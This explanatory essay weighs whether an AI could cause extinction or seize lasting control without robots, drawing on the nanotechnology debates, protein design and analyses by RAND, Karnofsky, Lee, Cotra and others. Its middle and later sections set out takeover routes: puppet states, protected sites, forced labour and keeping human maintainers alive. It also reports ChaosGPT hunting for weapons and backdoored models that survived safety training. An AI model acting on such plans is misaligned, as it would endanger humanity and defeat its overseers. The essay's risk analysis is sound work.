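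Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) do precise chemistry without them, because most atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and asked where an assembler would get them. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. An assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that nobody had found. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and the chemical groups around them would take the place of water and catalysts. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions.

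In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler was right about the fingers, and Smalley overstated the need for water, because chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. But Smalley's question about the list of reactions was a good one. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle partly answered it in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008). They calculated that nine molecular tools could build diamond structures and make more of the same tools, but nobody appears to have built the set.

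### The National Academies' review

Congress asked the US National Academies to examine the subject, and the National Research Council published the findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their speed, error rate and efficiency. It added that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

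The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and there is still no space elevator.

Researchers had already removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with a fine metal tip, then put single phosphorus atoms into the gaps. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter this finely, but the work was extremely slow.

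Errors are also a difficulty, because nothing corrects a mistake when molecules assemble themselves. The share of good products therefore falls as the number of parts rises. The next table gives the chance of building an object with no errors if a machine placed each atom separately. The object sizes come from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (If Anyone Builds It).

| Object | Atoms | One error in 10,000 | One error in a million | One error in a billion |
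|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear designed by Drexler | about 3,500 | 70% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| Object the size of a ribosome | 100,000 | under 0.01% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Object the size of a bacterium's motor | 1,000,000 | practically zero | 37% | 99.9% |

Drexler's machines would place small molecules, so they would need fewer steps. They also would not have to be perfect, because a population of replicators grows as long as each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before it fails. If each machine attempted five copies, an average of almost four could be faulty and the population would still grow.

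### What living cells prove

Microscopic replicators already exist, which is the best evidence that they are possible. Many algae double in 10 to 20 hours, using sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and some minerals. Their ribosomes can make almost any protein from genetic instructions, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood. Bacterial ribosomes, which consist of about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, can assemble themselves in a test tube under the right conditions.

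Yudkowsky and Soares think an intelligent designer could do far better than this. Evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, so it can't reach designs that are useful only when complete. They give the example of a nerve to a giraffe's throat, which runs all the way down the neck and back. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are also at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. An AI could start with proteins and use them to build tools of stronger material.

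Their example of the freely rotating wheel is weaker than it looks. They count only three cases in which it evolved, and conclude that evolution missed a simple and useful design. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* replies that rotating parts are rare in proteins because they are seldom useful there, and that several other proteins rotate where it helps. Some limits of living things may therefore be good design for life in water.

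The existence of cells proves only that cell-like replicators are possible, not diamond ones. The difference matters because no known cell makes computer chips. An AI that engineered microbes might have a weapon, but it would still need chip plants and power stations to keep running after its victims died. To replace robots, microscopic machines would have to build modern industrial products or something equally good, and no known organism demonstrates that they can.

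### What recent protein design shows

Computational design has advanced further for proteins than for any other part of Yudkowsky's scenario. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligent AI could predict how a chain folds. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020. Researchers now also choose a shape or function and use software to propose a chain that should have it.

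They have had the most success with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) that between 10 and 100 per cent of their designs worked, depending on the target. The company Chai Discovery tried the harder task of designing antibodies in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025). About 16 per cent of its designs bound their targets, and going from design to laboratory result took under two weeks.

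Enzymes are harder to design because they have to make a reaction happen. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Anna Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes for a reaction with several steps. The structures they measured differed from the designs by less than the width of an atom. The AI agents that improved a DNA-reading enzyme in 2026 had an easier task because they were modifying one that already worked.

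The success rates for binders and antibodies would have seemed remarkable ten years ago, but they come from laboratory tests, and the software could not predict which designs would fail. Chai tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, 20 designs would give at least one success for about 97 per cent of targets, but Chai had a success for only half. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and more designs of the same kind might not have helped.

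A binder also has only one function, while a replicator needs hundreds of parts that work together. The closest test of designing a replicator is *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), in which Clyde Hutchison and colleagues tried to make a bacterium with as few genes as possible. Their first design, based mainly on existing knowledge of biology, did not produce a living cell. After three cycles of design and testing, they made one with 473 genes, but they did not know what 149 of those genes did. An AI designing a new kind of replicator would have better tools than the team, which worked without modern AI, but it would have no working example like the natural bacterium they started from.

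### How many experiments an AI would need

Chemical calculations have to be extremely accurate to replace experiments. The rate of a reaction is proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy barrier, *R* is a constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in *E* changes the predicted rate tenfold. That error is less than 2 per cent of the energy of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. A designer can reduce the problem by choosing reactions with a wide margin for error, as Drexler tried to do, but this leaves fewer usable reactions.

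Yudkowsky and Soares expect building such machines to require mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest ways to shorten the testing. An AI could run many tests at once and untangle the confusing results by thinking harder. It could also build tools that make experiments faster, or engineer one bacterium to produce many drugs instead of ordering each from a laboratory. Automated laboratories already use simple versions of the first strategy. All of these are sensible ways to reduce the number of experiments, but they don't establish how few would be enough.

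For a rough estimate, suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and each has a 50 per cent chance of working after a two-week round of tests, as Chai's antibodies did. The chance that all ten work in the first round is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If the AI redesigns only the failures and each again has a 50 per cent chance, the probability that all ten work after *k* rounds is (1 − 0.5^*k*)^10. This is 73 per cent after five rounds, or about ten weeks, and 92 per cent after seven, or about 14 weeks.

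On those assumptions, testing would take months, which favours Yudkowsky and Soares. But the calculation doesn't account for parts that fail every time for the same reason, or parts that work separately but not together. It also uses success rates for proteins, which researchers have studied for decades. Machines made of diamond have no comparable record of tests for an AI to learn from.

Yudkowsky himself writes in *AGI Ruin* that developers could not practically train an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so it would have to apply skills it had learned elsewhere. Neither the AI nor anyone else would know whether those skills were good enough until it tried.

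### Cotra's and Lee's estimates

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra said that molecular machines might make AI self-sufficient before robots were ready. She imagined superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced something small, self-replicating and partly biological, and she found it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee did not rule it out and thought sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way, but he said it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He noted that people can build aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

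Cotra and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent something radically new, which cannot be settled by testing any existing system. Cotra's position is easier to defend because she claims less. She does not say the route is likely, and her version requires a laboratory with people and robots, while Yudkowsky's requires only a few deliveries and a helper. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also calls it highly uncertain whether tiny self-replicating machines are possible, and adds that someone would have to design them deliberately.

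Cell-like replicators are certainly possible, and diamond ones may be. Researchers can already design many single proteins by calculation, but they have not produced a replicator this way. The claim that an AI could build a replicator with only a few experiments has the least support of the three, and the fast version of the scenario depends on it.

### If this route did not exist

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that without molecular machines, an AI could not secretly build its own industry within weeks and then kill everyone before they could fight back. The essay describes a slower plan in which an AI rules one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots there for about a year, and then attacks the rest of the world.

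This plan has serious problems of its own. The essay concedes that hiding a robot economy comparable in size to the world's would be difficult. A year is also very little time, since even Binder's fully automated economy would need several years just to shift to the right mix of industries. Other governments would have time to notice, although they might not agree on what to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and they deliberately leave it out of the takeover story in their book. Karnofsky goes further in Cold Takes, arguing that AI systems no more capable than people could still win if they outnumbered humans and had more resources. His argument requires a great many AI systems and time for them to gain those resources, but no new physics or chemistry.

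How much ruling out molecular machines would lower the total risk therefore depends on what an AI would do instead. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10 per cent, with molecular machines as the means in 6 of those 10 percentage points. If an AI without them would still succeed in half of those cases, the estimate falls to 7 per cent. If it would almost never succeed, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent. Someone who expects AI to gain power gradually, through companies and governments that willingly give it control, would hardly change their estimate.

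## Which catastrophes require robots: the arguments compared

If molecular machines are impossible or decades away, an AI that meant to outlive humanity would need another way to replace human workers. Many writers conclude that it would have to have robots first. This dependence argument has four steps:

1. To kill everyone, or rule everyone permanently, an AI needs physical work to continue long after its first attack.
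2. People now do that work, or maintain the machines that do it.
3. An AI that killed those people or lost their cooperation would also lose its electricity, repairs and new chips.
4. It therefore needs machines that can replace people before it attacks.

The argument that a catastrophe requires robots covers only extinction and lasting takeover, since a mass killing can be a single act. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who give the same probability may therefore disagree about whether robots matter.

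### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would have refuted it. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, and set aside whether it would try. The table summarises the report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes at length.

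| Scenario | What the AI would need | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A role in launch decisions, control of weapons systems, or false information that persuades people to launch | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pandemic | Help from people or "generally capable robotics", then a way to reach isolated survivors | The team could not rule out extinction |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Chemical production on a huge scale, hidden from observers | A true extinction threat, though the AI's part in it was unclear |

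Vermeer argued in Scientific American that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction even in the worst case. If an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The pandemic scenario closely follows the dependence argument. The team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down", just when the AI would need to find the survivors.

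Greenhouse gases are an exception to the claim that physical work must continue, because they last for centuries. All the work is done before the gases are released, in chemical plants whose staff might not know its purpose.

But hiding that work would be very difficult. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, was entering the air from an unknown source. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell. RAND's scenario needs a few hundred million tonnes of gas. If factories made 300 million tonnes and one part in a thousand escaped, the leak would be 300,000 tonnes, about 23 times the yearly CFC-11 emissions that scientists detected. Governments would still have to find the plants and close them.

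The team also considered combinations of threats, in which each threat would need to kill fewer people. A small surviving population might then die in a later natural disaster. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but that nobody could rule it out.

Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. Nate Soares disagrees, saying on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

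Vermeer and Soares could both be right, because they have different AI systems in mind. Vermeer's AI would have to turn today's industry against people, while Soares's would have an industry so large that its mines, power stations and waste heat left people nowhere to live. Causing extinction as a side effect therefore takes far more physical capacity than killing people deliberately, and an AI with that much industry would probably have stopped needing human workers long before.

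### Taking control before killing anyone

A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

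One reader complained that this moved the goalposts, since RAND had chosen to study extinction. The complaint is fair, but the reply shows why the study cannot be used to estimate the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone directly and a separate 5 per cent chance of gaining lasting control. If half of the AIs that gained control later killed everyone, the total risk would be 2.6 per cent, or 26 times the direct risk.

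Rotterdam is a less convincing precedent than it seems from the death toll. German troops were already in the country and threatened to bomb other cities. After the surrender, most Dutch officials, police and railway staff went on working, so the occupiers needed few people of their own. When about 30,000 railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains. They also blocked food shipments to the western cities, and about 20,000 people died in the famine that followed. An AI without robots would have no staff of its own to bring in. However, the Netherlands needed foreign armies to free it, and after a worldwide takeover there would be none.

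The Observatory's reply changes the timing in the dependence argument but does not refute it. An AI that ruled people could order them to build the machines that would replace them, and it would need to stay in control only until those machines were ready. If people had a 2 per cent chance each year of overthrowing it, it would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting 15 years (0.98^15). That may be long enough if Binder is right about how fast automated industry could grow. If the machines took 50 years, which is Timothy B. Lee's median estimate, the AI would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long.

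### How an AI without a body could acquire an industry

In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win by outnumbering people. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run a great many copies. For example, if training took 10^30 calculations and each copy needed 10^14 a second, the same amount of computing would run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and their numbers might reach billions.

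Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The comparison leaves out the AI systems' dependence on us, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations. He thinks the AI systems would deal with this by acquiring protected sites. Once a site had enough weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. The AI systems would also build factories and military equipment before they fought. His argument that AI could start such a conflict without bodies therefore does not establish that it could finish it without them.

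Lee doubts that such a build-up could get far. In what is evidently his reply to a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory would need a permit in most developed countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled recruits would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first need to build ports and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make guns but not the heavy equipment for a global war. He concludes that people would notice and stop the AI long before it threatened the world.

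Hundreds of millions of copies would not remove these obstacles. But Lee describes an AI that has to hide from governments, and few of his objections would apply to a company that built robots openly with a government's support.

That is roughly how events unfold in *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Companies develop superintelligent AI first, and the United States and China let it direct their industries because each fears the other will do so first. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that a company with such an AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots for mining, construction and factory work. He expects the AI to learn to control robots very quickly but thinks making enough of them would take longer. In the scenario's worse ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, when robots already do the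 work.

The robots come first in this scenario, as the dependence argument requires. But that requirement gives people little protection, because they build the robots themselves for profit and military advantage. Events could follow the same order more slowly, with rival countries automating their economies and armies over 20 years and ending up in the same position.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can avoid that position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that policy should limit how much power people give to AI. They expect companies to hand over important decisions slowly, because an AI will have to perform well on less important ones first. This is a good safeguard against an incompetent AI, but a weaker one against an AI that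 behaves well only while little is at stake. Hubinger and colleagues have already trained models whose hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone can list in advance what an AI would need. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells one story of how a disaster might happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that they offer it only as an example. They claim that an AI much more intelligent than people would find some way to get physical power. This claim is hard to test because showing that one scenario would fail does not refute it. A reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The claim may still be true, but it does not identify a particular machine or factory for governments to watch.

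### Keeping robots out of reach

If an AI could not outlive humanity without robots, governments could try to stop it from getting them. In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, Butler finds much of *AI 2027* plausible but notes that its scenario depends on robots, which he thinks people can and must prevent. Lee would also rather keep AI away from weapons and important infrastructure than try to ensure that nobody creates a hostile AI.

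One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with the agility and manual skill to maintain power lines and servers. Another thought such robots would be safe enough if they took orders only from an operator on site, who could supervise up to ten of them. The first reader answered that an inspector can tell whether a robot has skilled hands much more easily than whether it has a secret internet connection. A third warned that keeping AI out of physical work would mean giving up large productivity gains, and preferred to give AI the right goals.

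An AI's need to practise physical work might give governments more time. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer doubts that companies will create minds as intelligent as ours, but she still thinks an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it. If she is right, an AI would have to train on real machinery before it could replace the people who run that machinery. The machinery's owners would see the training, but they would probably pay for it, since it would make the AI more useful to them.

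### AI systems that would not need robots

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI needs robots to kill everyone and then rule the planet. He accepts that an AI could do without robots if it died along with its victims, or if it ruled by enslaving people instead of killing them.

An AI might accept its own destruction if its goal were complete once everyone was dead. A person could give it such a goal. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. A more capable agent with the same instruction would have no reason to wait for robots. An AI that did want to survive could also attack too early if it overestimated what its machines could do. The dependence argument assumes that the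 AI understands what it depends on, and no one has tested how long AI would run without human labour.

To cause extinction, an AI that does not care about surviving would still have to reach people on remote islands before its power failed, or use something that kept killing afterwards, such as a contagious disease or a long-lasting gas. Indifference to survival therefore helps it much less with extinction than with mass killing.

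In principle, an AI could solve the maintenance problem by keeping some people alive. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and 1 per cent of humanity is about 80 million. But the survivors would have to include the right workers. Suppose five people share a job that someone has to do around the clock, and a disease kills 90 per cent of the population at random. The chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If a power station had 20 such jobs, the chance that every job still had a surviving worker would be practically zero. To keep its workers, an AI would have to protect them from the attack, so it would already need considerable control over who lived.

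Coercion can keep large numbers of people working for years. In 1944 more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them there by force, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce. They worked under armed guards and German foremen. An AI that relied on forced labour would also need people or robots to guard and supervise the workers.

Takeover might not require killing or forced labour. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical tasks. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards. An AI working towards self-sufficiency would probably have to take visible steps, and she suggests watching for them.

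*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of control, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions stop needing them. Robots matter to this argument because people who do indispensable physical work have some bargaining power, which they would lose as robots took over that work, even if no AI ever attacked anyone. That power has limits, since many governments have ruled for decades over people whose labour they needed and whose wishes they ignored.

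### Which dangers developers track

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. None of these frameworks includes control of robots as a separate category.

| Framework | Main dangers it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
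| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |

These categories suit mass-casualty events. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Software could contribute to harm on that scale without robots.

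The frameworks cover RAND's four requirements for extinction less well. Tests for sabotage are relevant to whether an AI has a harmful objective, and Google DeepMind's manipulation category is relevant to whether it could persuade people to help. Cyberattack tests cover part of an AI's ability to control physical systems. No category covers whether an AI could keep operating without human maintainers. OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a subject for research, but it uses the term to mean an AI copying itself to other computers, which people would still have to power and repair.

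The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, likewise treats loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation as separate risks, but does not treat robotics as one. According to Axios, the report concluded that today's AI systems cannot cause a loss of control.

The companies have a practical reason to leave robots out. They can test whether a model gives useful advice about weapons, but the danger from robots depends on how many exist, who can change their software and who repairs them, which model tests don't measure. Google DeepMind does separately test whether its robotics models recognise unsafe instructions, which helps to prevent accidents and misuse by a robot's owner.

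Research on robot safety is also at an early stage. Alt and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and say that researchers do not yet fully know which questions to ask. Vermeer and his co-authors are more confident in their RAND paper on robot attacks, where they think robots will bring more benefits than risks in most settings, and that companies could reduce the risks by properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machines. But that practice deals with faulty and hacked machines, and a government could not use it to judge how close AI was to running its own power stations and factories.

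### The least physical leverage for each outcome

The table compares writers who think AI could begin a takeover without robots to writers who put more weight on AI's dependence on people. The two groups disagree least about mass casualties.

| Outcome | Those who think AI could begin without robots | Those who stress its dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Network access and a few human helpers | Deception of the people who control nuclear weapons (RAND's team), or control of weapons that people have handed over (Lee) |
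| Takeover | Money, human allies and rented servers at first, then enough weapons to resist an attack (Karnofsky); a show of force and control of what people believe (Existential Risk Observatory) | Power over weapons and infrastructure that people have granted (Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor); people may still do the key physical work (Cotra) |
| Extinction | Lasting control, followed by any method (Existential Risk Observatory); an economy that robots run (Kokotajlo); some route that nobody can specify in advance (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Control of key physical systems and the ability to continue without people (RAND's team); robots that can replace people, unless the AI dies too (Turchin) |
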